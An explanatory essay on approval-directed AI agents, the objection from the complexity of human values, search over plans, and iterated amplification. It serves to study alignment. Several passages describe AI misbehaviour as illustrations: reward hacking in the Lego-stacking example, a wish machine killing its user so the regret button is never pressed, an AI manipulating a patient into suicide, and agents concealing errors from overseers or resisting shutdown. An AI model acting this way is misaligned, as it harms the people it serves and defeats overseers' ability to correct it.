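# Human approval instead of specified goals, and the objection from the complexity of values

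## What does it mean to guide an AI by approval instead of a goal?

Approval-direction is a way of building an artificial agent without giving it a goal. At each step, the agent takes the action it expects a particular person, its overseer, would rate highest after long thought. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the idea in 2014. His essay is preserved on the wiki Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In the comments, some of its first readers raised an objection, which still has no standard name. It concerns how much an AI must already know about people before their approval can guide it.

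Christiano was arguing against an assumption in most thinking about the dangers of AI, that AI systems would be goal-directed agents. Such agents choose actions by how well the predicted consequences serve a goal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this approach the standard model of the field. He considers it unworkable as a foundation for further progress because people can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly in the real world.

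*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes a 2017 robotics experiment in which Popov and colleagues tried to teach a reinforcement learning agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Such an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The researchers rewarded the agent for the height of the red brick's bottom face, since a stacked brick sits higher than one on the table. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead, which also raised its bottom face.

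### The complexity of value

The Lego mistake is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. Complexity of value is the claim that, in matters people care about, there is always more to fix, because human values have no short description and a simple stated goal leaves out things that matter. For the goal of curing cancer, Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds in brackets that the machine should do this without killing patients or causing other side effects. The "other side effects" are the hard part. A plan that kills every patient leaves no cancer. If that plan is forbidden, others could still empty the hospitals of everyone with a different illness, or test drugs on people who never agreed to take them. The stated goal rules out none of these plans, though any person would see what is wrong with them.

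Approval seemed to offer a way to avoid the endless list. A doctor would reject any of those plans at once, without first working out a theory of everything medicine ought to respect. If the AI can ask for such judgments or predict them, nobody has to write the exceptions down beforehand. This approach doesn't remove the complexity. When a critic accused Christiano of merely moving it elsewhere, he answered that he intended to move it into the AI's predictions of what the overseer would approve of.

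### The rule

Christiano's essay has two characters, a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A later post, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, turns this into the maximization of a function V and sets it beside an agent that maximizes a utility function U. With the uncertainty written in, the two rules look like this:

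Goal-directed agent: choose the *a* in *A* that maximizes E[ U(*w*) | *a* ]

Approval-directed agent: choose the *a* in *A* that maximizes E[ V(*a*) ]

Here *A* is the set of actions open to the agent at that moment, and *a* is one of them. In the upper line, *w* is the outcome, and U(*w*) is a number for how well it serves the goal. E is the expected value, which is the average of U(*w*) over every outcome the agent thinks possible if it does *a*, weighted by probability. In the lower line, V(*a*) is the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give *a* on reflection. This line also uses an expected value because Arthur is usually unsure what rating Hugh would give.

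Goal-directed and approval-directed agents both maximize something. *Possibility of act-based agents*, by IssaRice, collects several doubts, including whether an agent that picks the action with the highest approval score has escaped goal-direction. A goal-directed agent forecasts an action's outcome and scores it, whereas Arthur forecasts Hugh's verdict on the action. Hugh will think about consequences when he gives that verdict, and Christiano advises him to rate one action above another when he expects better results from it, but Arthur's choice depends on what Hugh expects, not on Arthur's own forecast of the results. In chess, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best after long study, and passes over a stronger move if Hugh would never see its point.

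Arthur's choices depend heavily on how Hugh rates actions. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives despite the 1% risk of disaster.

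Now suppose Hugh gives 0 for driving onto a bridge that falls, 1 for crossing a sound one, 1 for waiting at a bad one, and 0.995 for waiting when there was no need. (These figures are illustrative; Christiano gives none for this case.) The expected rating for driving is still 0.99. For waiting it is 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, which is a little over 0.995, so Arthur waits. If Hugh gave only yes-or-no verdicts, Arthur would be reckless even if every verdict were right. Christiano also suggests that Hugh mark down behaviour for being risky, and give a high rating for crossing only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe.

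### What Christiano hoped to gain

The first advantage is that there is less to specify. To write down U, someone must be able to say how good an entire future is, and an overseer would need extraordinary intelligence to judge that. Christiano links his idea to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means describing what is good by describing how to find out. Approval-direction applies the same approach to single actions, which are far easier to judge than entire futures.

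He illustrates how this reduces the overseer's work with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Endless reflection and research might reveal which one, but to get the right behaviour from the AI, the overseer only has to work out which box is the better bet given what the AI knows and how long it has to think. The designer also doesn't need to settle on a decision theory, a starting set of probabilities, or even the assumption that a utility function can represent human values. If a provisional answer to one of these questions had repugnant results, the overseer would give the resulting actions low ratings.

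Christiano's next reason is that a goal-directed agent's mistakes can become permanent. An agent with the wrong goal may never correct it, and a bad decision theory can persist in the same way. Arthur starts with few commitments. In a situation nobody foresaw, it does what Hugh would approve of there, and Hugh may approve of changes to Arthur's design or to the choice of overseer. The same reasoning applies to shutdown. An agent firmly instructed to turn itself off may calculate that it could serve its users better by staying on, but it will still shut down if the overseer would rate that action highest.

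Suppose the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and only glances at each proposal. Christiano argues that the resulting agent would behave half-heartedly and that people would soon notice, unless Hugh had approved of actions that hid the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is worse, because it has a motive to conceal the error from anyone who might fix it.

These arguments rest on a definition, and the essay reports no experiment. Whether failures are mild also depends on the kind of error. Errors spread evenly over all actions may do little harm, but if a blind spot makes one bad action rank highest, a maximizer will choose it. Christiano had worries of his own, but he was "cautiously optimistic" that Arthur could be as useful as a goal-directed agent without an extremely powerful overseer, and that people could define approval through examples. He thought the most important open question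 was whether anyone could build such an agent without goal-directed machinery inside it, and he hoped that approval could govern its internal steps too.

### Approval among the act-based agents

Christiano soon grouped approval-directed agents with two other designs in a post on Arbital. He called all three "act-based" agents, a name he credits to the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The other two are imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer them to take. All three follow what a person wants in the short term, as a means to whatever else that person wants, and have no long-term goal.

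Suppose an assistant has to answer an awkward email about a quarrel. The imitation learner writes the reply its user would have written. The narrow value learner infers that the user wants to end the quarrel before Friday's meeting and writes a reply to achieve that. The approval-directed agent looks for the reply the user would rate highest after studying the candidates, which he may never have thought of himself. In easy cases, all three might send the same message.

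Christiano again uses a chess move to illustrate "short-term". A person can have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), its near consequences (keep the bishop), the game, the reputation that a win would bring, and living a fulfilling life. Act-based agents are guided by preferences near the beginning of that list, though Christiano admits that he cannot say exactly where "narrow" stops or which differences along the way matter. A short-term preference can still be a considered one rather than a hasty one. A reader's gloss, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, illustrates this with the chess program AlphaZero. Its long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move that its neural network suggests immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after a very large search through possible continuations.

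The claim of safety applies to all act-based agents. Christiano argues that even a crude picture of people is enough to predict that a user would not approve of being killed, would not kill himself, and does not want to be killed as a step towards anything else. Act-based agents also share the main drawback, which is that they have only as much foresight as their users.

### Sign-off, prediction and training

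"Guided by human approval" can describe several quite different arrangements, and an argument against one of them may miss another.

The most literal form of approval is sign-off, in which a real person says yes or no to a proposed action before it happens. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman suggests a version in which the AI would have to ask a human for permission before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, rather than just press "OK", so the AI might have to teach some background first and even set a quiz. Schulman's rule covers only consequential actions, so something other than sign-off has to guide the rest.

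No human could approve every plan a capable AI considers. A plan here is a sequence of actions, which an overseer can judge as a whole or one action at a time. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) estimates that a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year, and that useful work by advanced AI would require evaluating billions or trillions. A human might be unable to evaluate even one of the AI's plans, because the AI would frame it in terms of its own inscrutable picture of the world. Byrnes concludes that the AI needs a learned substitute for the human, and asks what happens when the substitute and the human disagree.

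That substitute is part of the arrangement Christiano defined in 2014, in which the AI predicts how Hugh would rate an action without Hugh actually rating it. Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs at once, even while he rests. In the easiest case Christiano imagines, the designer has a system that answers questions in plain English, and asks it how good Hugh would say an action was, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The program asks this about every available action and takes the one with the highest expected answer. In a much harder case, the system handles only exact mathematical statements, so the designer must define Hugh's considered approval as an algorithm. Christiano thought it would be harder still to use a system that learns only from labelled examples of what Hugh approved, and in 2014 he was least comfortable with that case.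 When he republished the essay in 2018, he noted that he now thought it possible to aim at systems of roughly this kind.

In the remaining arrangement, a system learns from examples of ratings that people actually give. Arbital's *In defense of maximization* describes a system that takes most of its actions with no human involved. The overseer reviews a small fraction of actions before they happen, and the system chooses every action to get the highest approval in case that one is reviewed. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* gives a procedure with two learners. One proposes an action, and 99 times in 100 the system carries it out directly. In the remaining case, the other learner may challenge the proposal, and if it does, the human operator gives scores. Only scored episodes enter the labelled training data, so both learners in effect choose as though they will be scored.

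Training limits what "on reflection" can mean. A hypothetical Hugh can think for as long as the definition allows, but a real person has to produce each rating in a data set. Christiano describes interactions lasting perhaps a week, with help from existing AI systems, and calls it a big open question whether people would then be well enough informed to judge.

### The objection

One commenter on the 2014 essay raised both parts of the objection. First, people approve of actions because of the goals those actions serve, so an AI that searches over actions without a model of what the human wants has no way to narrow the search and will propose near-random things. Second, an AI with a good enough model to avoid this seems to add nothing to the human it models, because anyone who can simulate Hugh might as well have an upload of him, a hypothetical computer emulation of his brain. Another reader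 independently raised the second part in the comments under Christiano's *Recent AI safety work*, asking how Arthur would differ from an upload of Hugh.

The objection that proposals are nearly random applies most strongly to sign-off, where the human judges only finished proposals and does nothing to improve the proposer, the part of the system that generates candidates. It also applies to a system in training until the ratings have shaped what it proposes. An AI that predicts ratings can steer its search with its approval model, the learned predictor of Hugh's verdicts, which provides at least the beginnings of an answer. But this approach is also the most exposed to the charge of redundancy, because it relies on a stand-in for the overseer. Sign-off avoids that charge because Hugh himself judges the proposals. A system trained on ratings falls somewhere between, depending on how detailed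 a model of its raters it must form to score well.

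## Why would an AI that searches over actions need a model of the human's goals?

Imagine sign-off with an AI that has no idea what Hugh wants. The commenter on Christiano's 2014 essay expected near-random proposals from it. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The AI has a vast number of possible plans.
2. Very few of them are any good for Hugh's purposes.
3. Hugh's yes or no only filters the plans that the AI has already proposed.
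4. So if a good plan is to turn up in a reasonable time, something must steer the proposals towards it.
5. Whatever does the steering contains information about what Hugh wants.

The first premise holds even for small jobs. A program that answers an awkward email with 200 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10⁸⁰⁰ possible replies. Nearly all are gibberish, and most of the readable ones have nothing to do with the email.

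### Ten steps with twenty options each

For illustration, suppose a plan has 10 steps, the AI has 20 options at each step, and 10,000 of the resulting 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) plans are good. A blind proposer, which picks plans at random, will propose a good one about once in a billion tries. If Hugh takes a minute to evaluate each plan and works without stopping, he can expect to wait more than 1,900 years for a good one. If he works office hours for a 40-year career, at about 120,000 minutes a year, he has roughly one chance in 200 of ever seeing a good plan.

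Hugh could instead judge one step at a time. The AI reads out its 20 options for the first step, Hugh approves one, and they go on to the next. This takes at most 200 judgments, or a little over three hours.

The time saved is enormous, but it comes from Hugh's own judgment. To approve a first step, he has to know that a good plan can follow from it, and there are 20⁹ ways to continue, or about 500 billion. Even if all 10,000 good plans start with the same step, they make up only about one in 50 million of its continuations. Hugh must tell that step from the 19 others, none of which can lead to a good plan. If he can do this reliably, he has either worked out the plan in his head or knows the business so well that he recognises a promising start. In both cases Hugh does the planning and the AI only lists the options.

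The objection is strongest where the value of a step depends on what comes later, as in chess or a research project. It is weaker for a task like choosing ten dishes for a buffet, where Hugh can judge each dish without thinking ahead because a good dish is good whatever else is on the table.

Ratings can also give more information than a yes or no. If Hugh rates a buffet with six good dishes higher than one with five, even a blind proposer can change one dish at a time, keep every change that raises the rating, and finish within about 200 tries. Hugh's ratings then guide the search as well as filter its results, so the third premise is false for tasks of this kind. It's still true in effect where a near miss is worth no more than a complete failure, as with a safe that stays locked when nine of the ten digits are right.

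Replacing Hugh with a fast approval model helps too, up to a point. A program that judges a million plans a second would find one of the good ten-step plans in about 17 minutes without any guidance. But if the plans have 20 steps and the good ones become rarer at the same rate, about one plan in 10¹⁸ is good, and the same program would take about 33,000 years. Christiano's Arthur avoids this long search by choosing one action at a time, as in the version with 200 judgments. The planning is then done by the Hugh whose considered verdicts Arthur has to predict.

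### How much information a "no" carries

Information theory gives another way to see why blind search is so slow. It measures information in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If "yes" has probability *p*, an answer carries on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. When *p* is one half, this comes to exactly 1 bit. When *p* is one in a billion, it comes to about 0.00000003 bits. A "yes" would be worth a lot (about 30 bits), but it almost never comes, and each "no" rules out a single plan among ten trillion. Getting from a random plan to a good one takes about 30 bits, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. At 0.00000003 bits an answer, that means about a billion answers, which agrees with the earlier count.

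With better questions, the AI would get the same information quickly. Suppose Hugh could say whether a given half of all the plans contained a good one, then do the same for half of what was left, and so on. After 44 answers at most, the AI would have a good plan. But to answer, Hugh would have to know something about trillions of plans he had never seen.

| What Hugh judges | Judgments needed | What Hugh must be able to tell |
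|---|---|---|
| Whole plans that the AI picks at random | About 1 billion on average | Whether a finished plan is good |
| One step at a time | At most 200 | Whether a good plan can still follow from this step |
| Half of the remaining plans at a time | At most 44 | Whether a huge set contains a good plan |

Hugh has to know more already when there are fewer questions. A human who can only recognise a good plan when they see it can't make up for a proposer that has no knowledge.

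### Judging a plan and finding one

The difference between judging actions and finding them came up in a 2012 argument about "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows users a route and leaves the driving to them. In his sketch, the program works out what the user wants, then goes through every possible action, predicts and scores its outcome, and reports the action with the highest score.

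Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) points out that Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. To design such a program, he would start with a standard method called A* search. A* adds the distance already covered on each partial route to an estimate of the distance left, and extends the route with the lowest total first. Without the estimate, the program would search outward from the starting point in all directions, including away from the destination.

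His other example is the Rubik's Cube. A program can calculate exactly what any sequence of moves will do, but nobody has a perfect measure of how far one position is from another. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. Hugh could approve a solved cube at a glance, but his approval would be little help to a program twisting the cube at random. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and going through them at one per second would take about a hundred times the age of the universe.

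The cube example supports the claim that something must steer the search, but it also weakens the conclusion about what Hugh wants. Nearly everything researchers learned in those 30 years was about cubes. The human's goal, that every face should be a single colour, can be stated in one line. So an AI may need to know a lot about how the world works but very little about what its user wants. The fifth step of the argument has much force only for tasks where the user's wishes are hard to state.

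Karnofsky's tool starts with a human-quality understanding of what the user is asking for, so it doesn't propose plans blindly. Yudkowsky lists this understanding as one of four components that Karnofsky's sketch leaves unexplained. The others are a model of the world, a way to pick a plan without trying them all, and a way to explain the plan to the user. He expects the chosen plan to depend both on the user's goal and on which answers are easy for the AI to invent. A human who approves the final suggestion doesn't control which answers those are.

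Two years before Christiano's essay, he wrote that he had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had made little progress in stating it precisely.

### The wish machine

A blind proposer wastes Hugh's time but does little other harm, because he keeps saying no. A search with a simple goal is more dangerous, because it finds plans that work. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), also by Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary machine of this kind, the Outcome Pump. It uses a small time machine, not an AI, to reset time unless a specified outcome occurs, so the outcome always seems to come about by luck.

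The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If the chance is 99% when a coin lands heads and 1% when it lands tails, the odds go from even to 99:1 in favour of tails. If the user asks for something too improbable, the machine breaks down before it happens.

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and can't reach their elderly mother inside a burning building. The Pump can't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, far from the centre.

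The obvious repair is to forbid explosions, but then the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. If the user asks for her to come out alive, she could still have terrible burns, or someone else could die in the rescue. The user cares about all of these outcomes but didn't mention them. Each repair excludes one disaster that someone has thought of, and Yudkowsky says that the wish is turning into a giant table of the user's judgments about every possible course of events.

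A human rescuer wouldn't blow up the building, because the idea would never occur to them. Yudkowsky thinks this is why the wish sounds safer than it is. People don't consider plans they would find appalling, so they don't notice that their request allows such plans. When one person asks another for help, the helper's values rule out almost every possible plan before the helper consciously considers any.

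Yudkowsky gives a real example from biology. Some early biologists expected that if nature favoured groups with small populations, individual animals would evolve to restrain their breeding. When researchers enforced that kind of selection in the laboratory, the animals instead evolved cannibalism, especially of immature females. Mutations are random, and the researchers were selecting for small populations, which cannibalism produced. Yudkowsky says the biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves.

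The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, the part of the story closest to human approval. Every wish automatically gives a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses the button, which should steer the machine away from anything the user would hate. But as the user reaches for the button after the explosion, a burning beam falls and kills them. This future scores very well because the user never pressed the button.

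Christiano's rule would treat the beam differently, because Hugh would give a very low rating to dropping a beam on himself. The Pump's score depends only on whether a physical event happens, so anything that prevents the event produces a good score. The designer of an approval-directed agent has to make sure that its score represents Hugh's judgment of the action, not a future signal that the agent could block.

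A 2012 retelling, *value is complex and fragile*, has a different button that rolls back time so the user can try again with a more careful wish. The button works as a veto, much like sign-off. No mistake is final as long as the user survives to press it. But a veto can only reject outcomes, so the user may have to press the button a great many times before the machine finds an acceptable rescue.

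How badly the Pump behaves also depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose that firefighters would normally bring the mother out one time in 10, and that the gas main would explode one time in 100,000. If the user treats all futures with her outside the building alike, a rescue by firefighters is still 10,000 times as likely as an explosion. The explosion becomes more likely only if the user rewards distance so steeply that an explosion is more than 10,000 times as likely as a rescue to escape a reset. The ordinary probabilities therefore also guide the outcome, and a weak demand leaves them mostly intact.

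Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The story supports this for a powerful machine that acts on a fixed instruction without showing anyone its plan first. Approval-directed agents were meant to avoid fixed instructions, so the conclusion needs a separate argument to cover them. In a note of May 2024, he adds that the post is about the complexity of human values, which matters for what someone would have to get an AI to want, and not about what an AI could predict. The same distinction applies to the search argument, since an AI might have an excellent model of Hugh and still make bad proposals if it doesn't use that model to choose them.

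### Starting from random points

A 2021 comment thread under a post by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, describes how a search program could end up with plans like the Pump's. One participant had sketched an AI with a list of tests for acceptable actions. An action had to look less than 1% like causing destruction, less than 1% like something the supervisor would dislike, and so on. If no action passed, the AI would do nothing.

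Another participant replied by imagining a search that starts from random plans and looks for the nearest acceptable one. It would find adversarial examples, which here are plans that pass every written test but violate criteria nobody wrote down. The search changes a random plan only as much as the tests require, so everything the tests don't cover stays random.

Suppose that 20 things about a plan matter to Hugh, that a random plan has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, and that the written tests cover 12 of them. A plan that passes the tests has a (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256, chance of also getting the other eight right. On average, 255 of every 256 plans that pass have a flaw the tests don't cover.

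The commenter concluded that hand-written tests are useful only if the AI's ideas come from somewhere else. The commenter then asked whether the layer beneath the tests was a general AI that knew nothing about humans, with some human constraints on top, or another layer that had learned from humans. This argument explains where proposals come from more precisely than the 2014 comment does, but it concerns written tests rather than the approval of a person who can notice what the tests left out. The comment on Christiano's essay is still the fullest single statement of the objection, because it applies the search argument to human approval and adds the charge of redundancy.

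### Plans that work on the judge

A search can also go wrong by using the human's reaction as a means to its goal. The tool-AI exchange includes an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, which Yudkowsky simplified. Someone asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The AI reports that they will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost and make the report accurate.

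Yudkowsky uses this example to show how an AI can go wrong if its score depends on the accuracy of what it tells the human. If the score depends only on a good outcome, the AI may tell the patient something false that leads to that outcome. If the score depends on the patient's happiness, the AI has a reason to persuade them to take drugs. More proposals or more patience from Hugh would make a blind search useful, but neither would solve this problem, because the plan works by changing what Hugh believes.

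### How much steering is enough

In the ten-step example, the proposer needs about 30 bits of information to find a good plan, but the calculation doesn't require all 30 to come from a model of Hugh's values. If a rough guide raises the share of good plans from one in a billion to one in 100, it supplies about 23 bits, and Hugh can supply the other seven by rejecting bad plans for an hour or two.

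The example with 20 criteria is similar. Without any tests, only about one random plan in a million gets everything right. Among plans that pass the 12 written tests, one in 256 does, and Hugh could look through that many in a little over four hours. The list is badly incomplete and might be fatal as an instruction to a wish machine, but it filters out nearly all the plans that aren't worth showing Hugh.

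This depends on whether Hugh can see what is wrong with the bad plans. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, but no human can verify that the protein will fold as the AI claims. If Hugh can't tell a good sequence from a bad one, his answers add no information, and all 30 bits have to come from elsewhere.

A general-purpose AI would also need guidance for each new task, which a list written for one job can't provide. A complete specification of human values would be one source of that guidance, if anyone could write it. The search argument shows that the AI needs some source, but it doesn't rule out a much smaller one, such as a short goal for a task as self-contained as the cube, or a record of how people usually do the job.

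## If the AI can simulate its overseer, what does the AI add?

The most direct source of guidance would be a model of Hugh that predicts his ratings. The second part of the 2014 objection is that Arthur will choose actions Hugh would have rejected if this model is poor. If the model is perfect, Arthur does whatever Hugh would have told him to do, and his designers have put great effort into duplicating Hugh.

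This dilemma depends on the assumptions that the AI's model of Hugh is either poor or perfect and that a second Hugh would be no more useful than the first. Christiano disputes both assumptions but concedes part of the objection.

### Predicting a person without simulating one

The reader who asked how Arthur would differ from an upload had pictured a near-perfect simulation that does what a faster Hugh would do. Christiano replied that an approval-directed agent doesn't simulate a person, just as a goal-directed agent doesn't simulate the universe. A goal-directed delivery robot can use the time of day to predict whether a road will be busy, without modelling any drivers. Arthur can likewise predict many of Hugh's verdicts from rough regularities. On Arbital, Christiano suggests that even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove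 of actions that take control away from him.

Christiano also gives an example from his own programming. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, using a simple rule that gave mediocre results. Instead, he could have labelled some cases with the method he would pick and trained a model to predict his labels. The model could then choose a method, or request more labels when it was unsure. It would predict only this one kind of choice, which is far less than an upload of him would do.

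Christiano accepts the comparison as a limiting case. With unlimited computing power, Arthur would come to resemble an emulation of Hugh, just as a goal-directed agent would come closer to simulating the universe. But people can already train a system to predict approval more or less well, even though nobody can upload a person. Christiano also points out that Hugh can use Arthur's help when deciding what to approve of, so Arthur has to predict the verdict they would reach together. In the limit, this would be like an emulated Hugh with unlimited time, who could copy himself, hand parts of a problem to the copies and see their answers immediately.

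Yudkowsky has pointed out that it is harder to build a Go program that a scholar couldn't tell apart from the master Shusaku than to build one that beats him, and that a person imitating a pocket calculator perfectly would need all of the calculator's abilities on top of their own. By the same reasoning, an AI that could reproduce Hugh exactly would probably be more capable than Hugh. If such an AI adds nothing, it is because Arthur's rule leaves its extra ability unused.

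### The lesser of two abilities

Christiano describes this waste himself. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of his decisions. In Christiano's example of chess, suppose the best move gives up the queen for an attack that wins twelve moves later. Arthur won't play it if he doesn't find it, or if he expects that Hugh would see only a lost queen, even after long study.

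When Arthur can predict every one of Hugh's verdicts, Hugh's ability limits how well Arthur can act. Christiano writes that approval-direction then amounts to Arthur doing exactly what Hugh instructs. He thus concedes the second half of the objection, at least for perfect prediction. He considers the wasted intelligence a serious problem but not a dangerous one, because people can notice it and fix it by trial and error.

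But the Hugh who sets this limit has thought at length, perhaps with help, unlike the Hugh who would otherwise be playing chess. Arthur's contribution therefore depends on how much better this Hugh judges than the everyday one, and on how much time and effort he would need to make those judgments in person. Christiano offers five reasons for wanting Arthur anyway.

### Why Hugh might still want Arthur

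The simplest answer is cost and speed, because one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once. If Hugh takes five minutes to settle a customer's complaint, he can settle 12 in an hour, and a thousand Arthurs working at his pace can settle 12,000. None of them has to be wiser than Hugh. Christiano remarks that in many cases saving money and time is the whole point of automation. For routine work, this fully answers the objection that the AI is redundant, but it doesn't help people who want an AI to solve problems that Hugh can't.

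Longer thought should help with those. Hugh can hypothetically spend far more time on each decision than he really has, so a doctor with ten minutes for each patient could have an assistant that acts on what she would conclude after a day's reading. But the assistant would have to predict conclusions that nobody has ever reached. Byrnes (2026), in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that this becomes impractical when the thinking involves years of learning. He thinks language models are good at imitating an ordinary person, and also that person after a month of introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. He doesn't think they can imitate how that person changes during the month, at least not well enough to predict what the person would become after years of building a completely new field.

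Byrnes's reason is that a brain learns by changing its connections, while an imitator's parameters stay fixed once training ends. The imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes without making any. He argues that the only practical way to find out where such a long process leads is to run it, and that a system that runs it is learning for itself and no longer imitating Joe.

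A commenter objected that a language model can write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model that has never seen linear algebra receives textbooks on it. He predicts the model couldn't go beyond the books, because it would have to make sense of the unfamiliar concepts from scratch each time it produced a word, and its own notes would be as baffling as the textbooks. He says nobody has run this experiment. The commenter thought trial-and-error training might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, so the dispute is still open.

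Even if Byrnes is right, a modest version of Christiano's second reason still holds. A model might predict what Hugh would say after a few hours, which is the period in Christiano's simplest design. Christiano had a separate reason to keep this period short, since someone who thinks for a very long time may come to care less about the real world or become convinced that they live in a simulation.

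The third reason suggests a way around the chess problem. Hugh could rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of rating the final move. Hugh may never see why the queen sacrifice wins, but he can see why Arthur should examine forcing moves first and spend more time on positions where the estimate keeps changing. If Hugh approves of every step of the search, it may find a move that he would never have approved of had he judged only the move. Christiano says that such a system, in which Hugh thinks in depth about each of billions of small decisions a second, could be much smarter than Hugh.

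Those billions of judgments would have to come almost entirely from a model. At an hour each, Hugh would need about 114,000 years to make a billion of them, which would cover one second of Arthur's activity. Approval also can't guide every step of a computation. Christiano notes that a program can't check whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one part of memory to another, because working out the answer involves moving more numbers. At that level, the program follows fixed instructions or simple rules that someone chose because they tend to produce approved behaviour. Hugh's judgment therefore applies only down to the level where he can tell a good step from a bad one.

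Hugh can also have extra resources, such as powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. Hindsight changes the arrangement the most. If Hugh rates each chess move after seeing who won, Arthur gets the highest expected rating by playing the move most likely to win, whether or not Hugh understands it. Hugh's ability no longer limits Arthur, but Arthur now chooses moves by forecasting their results, much as a goal-directed agent would. As Hugh's ratings depend more on outcomes, Arthur becomes more useful, but his design also becomes more like the one it was meant to replace.

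### One round of iterated amplification

Christiano's last reason is that Hugh doesn't have to stay the same. Arthur can advise Hugh on his ratings, help him choose a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor himself. Iterated amplification turns this into a procedure, in which an overseer with AI helpers trains the next AI, whose copies then help the overseer train another. A critical post, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, writes one round as a formula:

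A[*n*+1] = Distil( Amplify( H, A[*n*] ) )

H is the human and A[*n*] is the agent after *n* rounds. "Amplify" gives the human many copies of that agent as helpers. "Distil" trains a new agent to do what this team does, but faster and without the human.

The two-box example shows what the helpers are for. Christiano writes on Arbital that to rate an AI's choice of box well enough to guide it, the overseer has to know everything the AI knows, and nothing more. Suppose the boxes start out equally likely and there are three independent pieces of evidence, with made-up strengths. The dealer's record favours box A by two to one, the weights favour box B by three to one, and an X-ray favours B by four to one. The combined odds are then 12 to 2, or six to one, for B.

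Hugh has time to read only the dealer's record, so he approves of A. An AI that has studied all three clues but follows Hugh's verdict will also choose A, and will get the diamond one time in seven. If it used its own knowledge instead, it would get it six times in seven.

In the amplification step, Hugh now gets three copies of A[0], each just capable enough to assess one piece of evidence. He gives one the dealer's record, another the weights and another the X-ray, and asks each copy how strongly its evidence favours one box over the other. Then he multiplies the odds and approves of B. The team repeats this for thousands of pairs of boxes. In the distillation step, the designers train A[1] on the team's verdicts until it can look at all three clues and choose at once. In the next round, Hugh gets copies of A[1], each able to judge a pair of boxes by itself, so the team can take on a larger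 question, such as which of 50 shipments to open first.

At first, Hugh can train the AI because he is smarter than it. Later, he and his helpers together have to be smarter than the agent they are training. If A[1] notices a scratch on a lid that none of the helpers mentioned, the team's verdicts won't reflect it, and A[1] will again know something that its overseer doesn't. So every round raises Christiano's open question of whether people with AI help would be well enough informed to judge.

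### Do the small steps add up?

In the diamond example, Hugh understands how the parts fit together. Yudkowsky doubts that this would hold for harder work. He imagines helpers that run for a single day, start with arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday metaphor. They could succeed by passing symbols around according to rules that none of them understood. But then their good intentions would have no effect, because none of them could tell whether the system was using the method for good or ill.

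Christiano answered that he wanted to start with weak agents that do no dangerous optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimization, and repeat. He wasn't assuming that a system made of well-meaning parts must itself be well-meaning. He agreed that harmless agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and that the scheme would then have failed. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can break intellectual work into small pieces, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

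Yudkowsky also compared the scheme with AlphaGo, a Go program that improves in a similar cycle. A search improves on the moves a neural network suggests, the network learns to suggest the improved moves, and the next search starts from there. The rules of Go determine who won, which provides an outside check on whether the program is getting better, but Hugh's team has only its own opinion to judge by. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. If he is right, human thinking still limits amplification, but that limit is far above what Hugh could manage in an afternoon.

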